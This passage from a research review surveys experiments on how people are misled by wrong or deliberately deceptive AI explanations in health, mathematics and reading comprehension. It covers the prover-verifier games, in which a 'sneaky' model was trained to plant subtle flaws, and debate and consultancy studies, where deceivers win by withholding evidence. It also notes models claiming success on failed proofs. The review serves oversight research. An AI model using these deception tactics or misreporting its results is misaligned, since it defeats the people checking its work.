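A simpler explanation is that the quiz grouped questions too broadly. Its general-knowledge questions covered history, geography, literature and biology, and averaging them would hide any differences among those subjects. The studies also used different models, measures and comparison groups. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools comparisons between AI and human persuaders, attributes much of the variation in their results to such differences in context.

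None of the four projects gave people the same false claims both as single explanations and in conversation. To find out whether conversation changes the order of the subjects, researchers would need to do that with one model and several subjects, and randomly assign who can reply. If the differences between subjects shrink because the AI can answer doubts, they should shrink most among people who challenge it.

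## Health and science claims judged by lay readers

Few people without medical training know offhand whether two medicines are safe together, and a technical source may not help them. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, health was one of the two subjects in which participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones. That experiment used exam questions, but people also ask chatbots about everyday concerns such as a cough, a mole or heartburn. In experiments on everyday health questions, results differ on how often people believe a wrong answer.

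### Explanations compared with evidence

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared people who read an AI's explanation of a claim with people who read the evidence. The claims covered general knowledge, and their writers had drawn them from Wikipedia to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims.

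GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from ChatGPT's early period, judged each claim using ten Wikipedia passages and explained its verdict. It was correct for 78% of the claims, and its wrong explanations were mistakes, not deliberate deception.

| Correct judgments | When GPT-3.5 was right | When GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
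| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Wrong explanations lowered accuracy by 14 points, from 49% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. Right ones raised it by 26 points. Right explanations moved accuracy 67% of the way to a perfect score, while wrong ones moved it 29% of the way to zero, so readers didn't simply accept every explanation. The figures for wrong explanations are rough because each person saw only four or five of them.

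When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who had only the passages did better than people who also had its explanation. Those with both spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, about as long as those with only the passages (2.5) and longer than those with only the explanation (1.0). They apparently read the evidence, but the explanation may still have misled some of them. Kim and colleagues later saw a similar pattern with linked sources.

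The passages for checking GPT-3.5 were incomplete for 18.5% of the claims, and the model was wrong more often on those claims. Based on its accuracy rates, about 27% of the claims it got wrong had incomplete passages.

Some readers who were given a wrong explanation and no evidence still answered correctly, most often because the explanation contradicted itself (40.7%). One explanation called a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then listed facts that confirmed it.

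The group shown explanations for both sides came closest to a test of deliberate deception, because GPT-3.5 was instructed to argue both that each claim was true and that it was false. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. One explanation ranked him third and the other fifth, but both gave the same total of 2,326 wins, so readers could not tell from the page which rank was right.

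Si and colleagues had no group that saw only the verdict, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the reasons.

### Medical answers beside doctors' answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 health questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an American website where physicians answer questions from the public. The researchers had GPT-3 answer the same questions, and four physicians rated its answers. The researchers classed 56% of these answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. Again, the errors were not introduced deliberately.

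In the second of three experiments, 96 people each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who had written them. The ratings below run from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

| | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
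| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. They trusted low-accuracy answers only 0.20 points less than high-accuracy ones.

These results are less alarming than the paper's title, partly because an answer could be labelled "low accuracy" without being wrong. Four physicians rated each answer, with three points for "yes, accurate", two for "maybe" and one for "no", and a total of nine or less counted as low. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" scored nine and so counted as low, although no physician had called it inaccurate.

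The physicians may also have rated GPT-3's answers too harshly. Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians rate both sets of answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. Physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers significantly lower. If the original ratings had the same bias, some of the "low accuracy" answers were acceptable, and the lay readers were right to trust them.

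Style probably mattered too. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand (3.97, compared with 4.48 for low-accuracy GPT-3). One doctor began in clinical shorthand and then repeated the whole question before advising a visit to a neurologist. Asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, another simply said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed", a cautious answer that gives a lay reader little reason for suspicion.

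The participants only imagined themselves as patients, so their answers are a weak guide to what real patients would do. Some people do act on bad advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism, a form of poisoning, after following advice on eating less salt, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

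### What reasons add to a wrong diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested wrong diagnoses with and without explanations. They asked 623 people without medical backgrounds to judge whether the skin mark in each of 12 photographs was a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image-recognition system diagnosed ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. One group saw only the diagnosis and the system's confidence. The others also saw a heat map of the image, similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures.

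| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Wrong diagnoses reduced accuracy by 6.5 points more when they came with written reasons (the explanation increment). The researchers' statistical model estimates the increment at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3, so the true value could be anything from negligible to large. The result still differs from that of the trivia experiment, where reasons added almost nothing to the effect of a false verdict. This may be because GPT-4V could cite features that people could see for themselves in the photograph, while GPT-3's trivia explanations often just restated the verdict.

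The first system's wrong diagnoses were unintended, but GPT-4V wrote its explanations to support whatever diagnosis that system had produced. A deliberately deceptive system would work in much the same way, so this experiment is more relevant to deception than most studies of AI errors.

People using this system still did better with the explanations, because the AI's diagnosis was right five times out of six. Their accuracy rose by 7.7 points with written explanations and 4.8 points without them. The explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong, so on these figures they improve accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But someone who wanted to deceive a particular patient could make sure the AI was wrong when it mattered.

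Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that the people who did worst without the AI deferred to it most. A vague statement such as "the border looks irregular" is harder to contradict because it fits many moles.

### One false diagnosis, step by step

In one of the cases that Xu and colleagues describe, the photograph showed a dysplastic naevus, an odd-looking mole that is not cancer. The system called it a melanoma. GPT-4V then compared the mole with the standard warning signs of melanoma and found that it matched them on symmetry, colour and border. The argument has four steps:

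| Step in the argument | What a reader needs to check it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the mole doesn't match the other. | The photograph | The reader agrees. |
| The border and the colours are irregular. | The photograph, and some idea of how irregular a normal mole can be | The reader probably agrees. |
| Asymmetry, irregular borders and several colours are warning signs of melanoma. | A source, such as a public health leaflet | The source confirms it. |
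| This mole is therefore a melanoma. | Training, and often a laboratory test | The conclusion is wrong. |

Only the last step is false, and a lay reader can't test it. Every check the reader can make supports the wrong answer, so a careful reader may end up more convinced than a careless one. In the simple model of checking, c could be close to 1 and e would still be close to zero.

Access to sources would help only readers who knew what to look for. A leaflet lists the warning signs of melanoma, but readers here need to know that harmless moles can have them too. To find that out, they would first have to wonder how often the signs are a false alarm, and nothing in the explanation raises that question.

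A little medical training may not protect people from misleading explanations either. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation. The misled students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so they could not depend on it to decide when to look something up.

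### Deliberately false health advice

Lay readers often noticed when researchers deliberately showed them wrong advice about common symptoms. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot conversations about five health problems. They had an AI tool write three conversations for each problem, two with accurate advice and one with inaccurate advice.

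| Share who judged the advice accurate | Accurate advice | Inaccurate advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 83% | 27% |
| Rash | 76% | 22% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 75% | 36% |
| Heartburn | 74% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 68% | 17% |

People trusted the inaccurate advice less, by about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Wrong health answers had no such disadvantage in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. Part of the difference is probably that people have experienced heartburn and fever, but few have any experience of how the larynx closes.

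The survey's design explains another part. Everyone saw the conversations in the same order, and for each problem the inaccurate advice came just after accurate advice about the same complaint. Participants could compare the two, which a person using only a deceptive chatbot can't do. The order may also have exaggerated the differences between problems, because heartburn and fever came last, when people had already seen several inaccurate answers. Each problem also had only one inaccurate answer, which may have been easy or hard to spot for reasons particular to that answer. No clinician verified which advice was accurate. The conversations consisted more of brief advice than of argument, so the survey provides little evidence about how people would respond to a well-argued false explanation.

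Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, used more developed texts. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, they took rumours about food safety and disease that experts had debunked, and had GPT-4 write social media posts that repeated or corrected them. Each of the 433 participants rated eight posts, half of them false. Labelling a post as AI-generated reduced trust in the true posts and increased it in the false ones. The label should have made people cautious, but it made them worse at telling true posts from false ones. Unlike the bare verdicts in other experiments, it disclosed who wrote the post, not whether the claim was true.

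An explanation can contain deliberately false science without being deceptive in the strict sense. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), 99 people each judged one of three GPT-4 dialogues that recommended exercise for mental health. The most pseudoscientific version included the claim that working muscles produce electromagnetic fields that "realign neural pathways". The reasons were invented, but exercise does help with mental health, so a reader who followed the advice would probably benefit. An experiment like this measures whether people recognise bad science, and those who don't may still avoid a wrong conclusion about what to do.

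### Firm opinions and no opinions

Health and science may be the most vulnerable subjects because the step that decides the answer to many medical questions, like the last step of the melanoma argument, requires training that neither common sense nor a leaflet can replace. But many people already have firm opinions about some medical topics, such as vaccines. Hardly anyone has an opinion about whether cannabis is safe with lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, which was part of one question in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues.

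An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a deceptive explanation multiplies a reader's odds that a false claim is true by four, and an honest one divides them by four. (A belief of 50% means odds of 1, and a belief of 80% means odds of 4.)

| Belief in the false claim beforehand | After a deceptive explanation | After an honest explanation | Honest-deceptive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
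| 5% (firmly rejects it) | 17% | 1% | 16 points |
| 50% (no opinion) | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 95% (firmly believes it) | 99% | 83% | 16 points |

The explanations are equally strong in every row, yet the gap is nearly four times as large for the reader with no opinion. An experiment on vaccine claims could therefore find a small effect and one on drug interactions a large effect, even though both would be classified as health. A small gap isn't always good, because a reader who firmly believes the false claim is hard to deceive further but also hard to correct.

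None of these experiments compares vaccines with drug interactions. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) studied the influence of medical scepticism on how credible people find AI health advice, but general distrust of medicine is not the same as a belief about one vaccine.

In the comments that Si and colleagues collected, people who followed the AI often wrote that they knew nothing about the topic and would just trust ChatGPT. When people rejected a correct explanation, the most common reason (46.4%) was personal knowledge or a guess. One participant had toured Alcatraz, the former prison, and seemed to remember a music room for well-behaved inmates, so the AI's correct verdict that the claim was false did not persuade them.

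Health is too broad a category to rank. People seem most vulnerable to deceptive explanations when they have no prior opinion and need training to judge the decisive step. Questions about two medicines usually meet both conditions, while questions about heartburn often meet neither. Whether health looks like the most dangerous subject or an ordinary one may therefore depend on the mix of questions in a study.

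## Logic and mathematics problems

Lay readers could confirm every step of the melanoma argument except the decisive one. A self-contained mathematics problem has no step like that, because everything needed to test the answer is on the page. People should therefore be hard to deceive about mathematics, and the negative trust gap that Fan and colleagues found for the subject fits that expectation. However, many problems don't have an answer that readers can simply try out, so they have to follow the argument, which takes more time and skill.

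### An impossible age and a false proof

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a solution by a model that the company had trained to write convincing wrong answers. The task is to find the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The model's solution gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75.

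Both multiplications are correct, so a reader who only rechecks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. Putting the answer back into the problem exposes the error immediately. If the father is 75, Shawna is 15 and Aliya is 5, but the problem says she is 3. (The father is 45.)

This kind of check can fail when a wrong answer meets most of the conditions. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind OpenAI's summary, includes a wrong solution to a problem about two flatmates who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution miscalculates 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and gives each flatmate's share as $100. Two payments of $100 buy four gallons, which is enough to cover the area, so the answer seems to work. To find the error, a reader has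 to check whether three gallons would be enough. Three gallons cover 1,200 square feet, so each flatmate owes only $75.

A false proof can be even harder to catch. Suppose an AI claims that if a² − b² = 5(a − b), then a + b = 5.

| Step | Reason given | Is it valid? |
|---|---|---|
| a² − b² = 5(a − b) | This is the assumption. | Yes |
| (a + b)(a − b) = 5(a − b) | Factorise the left side. | Yes |
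| a + b = 5 | Divide both sides by a − b. | Only if a and b differ, because otherwise a − b is zero |

A reader who tests the claim with examples will probably become more convinced. The numbers 2 and 3 satisfy the equation and add up to 5, as do 1 and 4 and every other pair of different numbers that satisfies it. The claim fails only when the two numbers are equal. For example, 1 and 1 make both sides of the equation zero but add up to 2. A reader might try that pair by luck, but the reliable way to find it is to check whether the divisor in the last step could be zero. This takes only school algebra, but the reader has to know to check.

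*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes the same danger in longer proofs, where a single wrong assertion can make the whole argument unsound even though the later steps follow from one another and there is no obvious sign of the error.

### Solutions trained to convince

The solution about Shawna's father came from an experiment that trained two models of the GPT-4 family against each other. Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions to grade-school word problems from incorrect ones. They then trained a much larger model, the prover, in two roles. The "helpful" role was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that it rated highly. In the next round, they trained the verifier on the solutions it had misjudged, so the prover had to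 mislead it in new ways.

To calculate the reward, the researchers took the verifier's score for a solution and subtracted the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem. If the result was positive, the prover gained that amount when the solution fitted its role and lost it when it didn't. Otherwise the reward was −1. In the sneaky role, the prover therefore gained 0.8 for a wrong solution that scored 0.8 above average, lost 0.8 for a right one with the same score, and lost 1 for any solution that scored no higher than average.

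The prover was instructed to introduce a subtle flaw and not point it out, so its deception was deliberate. It was also trained to convince, but the training rewarded it for convincing a small model rather than a person.

In a pilot, ten contractors had one minute to judge each solution. They correctly labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions, but that share fell with each round of training. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may be flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, during which practice should have improved their judgments but fatigue could have worsened them.

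The published examples also don't show clearly how subtle the errors became. In one problem, Bart burns five logs a day from November 1 to February 28 and gets 75 logs from each tree. In a wrong solution from a late round, which the verifier rated highly, November has 11 days, 28 − 11 = 14 and 70 ÷ 75 = 16.67. The final answer is 17 trees, but the correct answer is eight. This would probably fool few adults, even if they had only a minute to check it. Errors from a model trained to convince people could be much harder to catch.

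The main experiment was larger but didn't include the sneaky solutions. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator, and the analysis covers 15,983 judgments. Some solutions came from a model that the researchers had rewarded only for correct answers. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models. The model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

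Nobody had trained this model to deceive, and its answers were no harder to test than before. However, the contractors were asked to judge the whole solution and told that they didn't need to solve the problem themselves. The experiment therefore measured how well people follow an argument under time pressure, and provides little evidence of how well they would do if they checked the answer by substituting it into the problem.

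Solutions from the helpful role were easier to judge, but the model solved fewer problems than one rewarded only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions so that less capable systems can check them. This may avoid the loss of accuracy, but people may not be able to check a solution that a weaker model can.

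### An argument for every option

Answers to logic questions often can't be checked by substituting them into an equation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, each with four options. For comparison, other participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

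The advice came from RoBERTa, a language model that predates ChatGPT, and its wrong answers were unintentional. RoBERTa could not explain its choices on the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote the explanations. The researcher shortened a preparation book's explanations for the right options and made up supporting arguments in the same style for the wrong ones. The wrong explanations were as deliberate as those in experiments on deception, although a person wrote them. A comparison group saw only RoBERTa's answer and its confidence.

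| | Logic questions | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people alone, in pilots | 67% | 87% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the AI | 65% | 84% | 84% |
| Effect of explaining the AI's choice when it was wrong | Lower accuracy | Lower accuracy | 5% higher accuracy |
| Participants who said they mostly ignored the AI | 11% | 23% | 30% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy was no better than in the group that saw only the answer and the confidence score.

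Logic problems followed the same pattern as beer reviews, and explanations helped people resist wrong advice only with book reviews. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people working alone correctly judged the book reviews that the AI got wrong. Participants may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. If so, they resisted its wrong advice because they already knew the answer, rather than because they could inspect its reasoning.

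Few people used the explanations to check the AI. Among those who described using them, 17% of people judging reviews said they did so to check the AI's reasoning, compared with 2% of people answering LSAT logic questions. Yet participants earned 30 cents for each correct LSAT answer, plus bonuses for high scores. The researchers suggest that checking was more work on the LSAT, where a question took about a minute, compared with 17 seconds for a review.

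The form of the questions may also have made checking harder. A short argument for a wrong option can be sensible but weaker than the argument for another option. To reject it, the reader has to compare the options, which is much of the work of answering the question without help. Another version of the experiment showed arguments for the AI's two most likely answers, but on the LSAT this did not significantly change overall accuracy.

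### Students and wrong solutions

Students have stronger reasons than most study participants to notice errors, because they want to learn the material. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, using an introductory statistics chatbot that they had programmed to make specific factual errors. The 177 learners could consult an online textbook and search the web, and received a small bonus for reporting errors.

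Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a university press release about the experiment, gives the main results. Learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Their accuracy on the affected practice problems was 25–30%, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors. Taking the middle of each range, the errors reduced the number of correct answers by more than half. The low scores suggest that most learners did not notice the errors, though some may have noticed one without reporting it. The comparison is less secure than a fully randomised one because the design was quasi-experimental and the groups may have differed in other ways.

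Many learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works badly for beginners, who know too little to notice a conflict. The chatbot's errors also lowered accuracy more for learners with less prior knowledge. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported errors more often.

The kind of error probably mattered too. Students can't check a false statement about a statistical concept by putting it back into the problem, as they can with an age. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an analysis of AI feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot, such as rejecting "30 cents" in place of 0.30 euros, from convincing but wrong explanations that students may absorb without noticing. A calculator does little to expose a wrong method, and wrong methods may be more common than wrong arithmetic. The Hechinger Report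 describes a study of school mathematics in which ChatGPT's arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time and its method 42% of the time.

In a randomised trial with a more encouraging result, *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners feedback from a language model on 12 mathematics problems. The feedback contained the model's own errors in none, half or all of the cases, and a fourth group received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved more than those who received no feedback, but they also spent more time on the problems and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and learned by working through them.

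The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. Perhaps learners soon notice when a source is always wrong but keep trusting one that mixes right and wrong answers. The trial doesn't establish this, but it would matter for deception, because someone who wants to mislead students would have good reason to mix in good advice. Prior knowledge helped, as it did in the statistics experiment. Learners who knew more were better at recognising inaccurate feedback.

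Students also miss errors when their assignment is to find them. *VArsity* (2025) describes a power engineering class that had to analyse a solution by OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 that contained three mistakes. Of the 30 students, 11 found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. One student had first solved the problem alone, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and didn't know how to continue. Solving a problem independently is usually a good way to check an AI's answer, but it doesn't reveal a mistake that the person and the AI both make.

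Students sometimes catch errors unprompted. In conversations published in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), one student noticed that ChatGPT had given an average as 11 instead of 12.167, and another noticed that it had overlooked a number that belonged to two sets. ChatGPT apologised or conceded the point each time, but a deceptive chatbot could have defended its answer. Such a defence would matter most for a student who doubted the answer but had no calculation to support the doubt.

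Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that learners detected more errors of logic when a chatbot gave shorter answers, although they didn't consult other resources more often. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

### False proofs without a warning

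There is little controlled research on how often people accept false proofs by AI, but models rarely warn that their proofs are wrong. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), models attempted the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They almost always claimed to have succeeded, while human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of AI proofs with human grades, models admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. OpenAI's o3 made all but five of those admissions.

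The Olympiad solutions often treated a crucial step as trivial without justifying it, so not every step of these proofs was open to inspection. A reader has to notice the gap and then work out whether anything could fill it. These omissions weren't deliberate, but a model instructed to deceive could leave out a step on purpose.

People who grade proofs carefully also make mistakes. In *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), human judges of proofs in the corpus were right 90.4% of the time. This figure combines correct and incorrect proofs, so it doesn't measure how often judges accepted an incorrect one. The best models came close, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 85.4%. Models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs than in those of other models.

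Asking a chatbot to check its own proof is therefore a weak safeguard. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), three GPT models attempted randomly chosen mathematical conjectures, and a new instance of the same model reviewed each proposed solution. This review has the same limitation. According to the paper, the two instances may share errors, so passing the review doesn't mean the problem is solved.

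### Checkability, habit, skill and time

Comparing the studies of engineering students and statistics learners gives a rough guess at why people miss errors. The engineering students had to look for errors and found 50 of a possible 90 (56%). If the statistics learners also recognised 56% of the errors in the answers they checked, their 15% reporting rate would mean that they checked about 27% of the wrong answers (0.15 ÷ 0.56). On that assumption, getting them to check every answer would raise detection from 15% to 56%, while making every check succeed would raise it only to 27%.

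The two groups differed in training, subject and the kind of error they faced, so these numbers are only an illustration.

Skill helps people check an answer, as with the division by zero, and notice when one needs checking. This may be why prior knowledge made a difference in both the statistics experiment and the mathematics trial. The role of time is less clear, because none of these studies varied how long people had to judge the same wrong solutions.

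When an answer can be checked, people can protect themselves from a deceptive explanation, but only if they have the habit of checking and know how to do it. It is still unknown whether deceptive explanations mislead fewer people about short arithmetic problems than about trivia, as the theory predicts. Researchers could test the habit of checking by showing people deceptive solutions to problems like the one about Shawna's father and telling half of them to put each answer back into the problem. If that half rejected nearly all the wrong answers while the others accepted many, it would mean the others were misled because they weren't in the habit of checking.

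## Reading comprehension with and without the text

Reading comprehension seems to be the most direct test of whether being able to check an answer protects people from deception. Unlike with a self-contained mathematics problem, an experimenter can withhold all or part of the story needed to check the answer and count how many more people accept a wrong one. The results so far are less clear than this design would lead one to expect, and some of the highest error rates come from people who had the whole story.

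### Questions about long stories

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about English passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), contributors read a whole passage before writing questions about it. People answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, but only half under tight time limits. On a set of especially hard questions, most people who had 45 seconds with the passage answered incorrectly, while everyone with unlimited time answered correctly.

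One story is about Si Pond, a newly retired space pilot, and the question is what showed his humbleness. The right answer is that he didn't realise he would count as a celebrity in an exclusive bar, and the wrong one is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. A writer who had to defend the wrong answer quoted lines from the story saying that Si would have preferred something more useful than a watch and didn't share his employers' idea of a decent income. A reader who looks up these lines will find them, so to reject the argument, the reader has to notice that modest wants are different from humbleness and know about the scene in the bar.

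The time readers have matters as much as whether they have the text. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes to read. A person gets through about 8% of it in 90 seconds, 15% in three minutes and 25% in five minutes. Someone with the text and three minutes can search for a phrase or read around a quotation, but can't find out what happens in the rest of the story.

### The story in hand, and little time

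In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a passage and a choice of two answers. Experienced writers, not an AI, wrote a short argument for each answer and picked up to three quotations to support it. Workers answered some questions with the passage alone, some with the passage and the quotations, and some with the passage, the quotations and the arguments.

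For about half of the questions, the wrong option had fooled hurried readers and also tempted people who knew the whole passage. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the passage alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the arguments added too. The quotations seem to have helped a little, but the arguments did not. In a pilot, changing the time limit to 60 or 120 seconds made almost no difference, perhaps because all three limits are far too short to read the story.

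The follow-up *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a written reply to each argument. It gave 16 selected judges five minutes for each judgment and let them abstain. They chose the wrong answer 17.1% of the time with the passage and quotations, 20.4% with the arguments as well, and 20.7% after also reading the replies. The differences were not statistically significant, and they disappeared when the researchers changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure.

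The judges in these two experiments saw arguments for both answers, so the results don't measure how often a deceptive argument succeeds on its own. Some of the arguments were hard to check even with the passage at hand. In one story, an alien ship carries off a group of humans. The argument for the wrong answer claims that the ship's "masters" are probably bounty hunters, since they want their captives unharmed. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge can't confirm that by reading a quarter of it. A word search would help, but it could miss the idea if the story expressed it in other words.

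### One adviser and no story

In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, so no one challenges a deceptive argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to everyday chatbot use, where a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer. The two situations have a similar structure, but experimenters usually make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, and they tell the judge so.

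*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, judges knew the question and the two options but could not read the story. They saw only a single consultant's arguments and the quotations the consultant chose, which the software marked as genuine. They could ask questions for as many rounds as they liked, with no time limit, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. The consultants were either people, mostly from a university debating team, or GPT-4.

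| Consultant | Sessions | Judges right when the consultant was right | Judges right when the consultant was wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | About 88% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 76 | 74% | 87% | 13% |

The 88% follows from the overall accuracy of 74%, if half of the consultants argued for each side.

Human consultants persuaded the judge to accept a wrong answer in two sessions out of five. The judges knew that the consultant might be lying, and many had practised this kind of deception themselves, because the same group of people took turns as judges and consultants. The judges also knew almost nothing about the story beforehand, so nearly all the persuasion had to come from the consultant's reasons and quotations.

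GPT-4 was much worse than people at deceiving. It quoted less than half as much text per round, and about a quarter of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch it in a clumsy lie or get it to make a good case for the other answer, and that either was a strong hint that it was arguing for the wrong answer. When GPT-4 was honest, judges got no such hint and were left with some doubt. With only 76 sessions, however, the difference between 87% and 74% could be due to chance. GPT-4 may also have deceived poorly because it was trained to be helpful and honest, or because the prompt didn't bring out its best lies.

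In 52% of the sessions with human consultants that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. These consultants could succeed by withholding passages, without inventing anything, because a judge who didn't suspect that a passage existed couldn't ask for it. On average, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story. In the simple model of checking, such a judge may be willing to check every claim (a high c), but the consultant keeps e low by controlling what a check can reveal.

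Judges were also overconfident. They gave each answer a probability, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right one, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1, while one who gives the right answer only 5% scores −4.3 before any deduction for extra rounds. Judges of human consultants picked the right answer 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, so they would have scored better by answering 50% at the start. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of the 1.24 points lost, and most of the rest comes from judges who were confident in the wrong answer.

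Accuracy rose to 84% with two opposing human advisers instead of one, mainly because an opponent could produce the quotation that a dishonest adviser had left out.

### A more persuasive consultant

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a stronger AI consultant and again withheld the story from the judges. The consultant, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model picked the one most likely to persuade. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only the verified ones. The exchange lasted three rounds of up to 300 words each.

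The researchers chose 21 judges from a group of 30 people, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their reasoning. The judges were right 60% of the time when they had only the question and the two options, 78% with a consultant and 88% with two opposing advisers.

Khan and colleagues plot judges' accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants and write that judges struggled with the wrong ones. Overall, judges were right 78% of the time. If the two kinds of consultant were equally common, judges were right at least 56% of the time when the consultant was wrong, since even perfect accuracy with right consultants would give (100 + 56) ÷ 2 = 78. If they did equally well with both kinds, the figure was 78%. Judges therefore accepted between 22% and 44% of the wrong answers, more than the 13% that GPT-4 achieved in the earlier experiment. Better selection of arguments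 may be the reason, although the judges and questions differed too.

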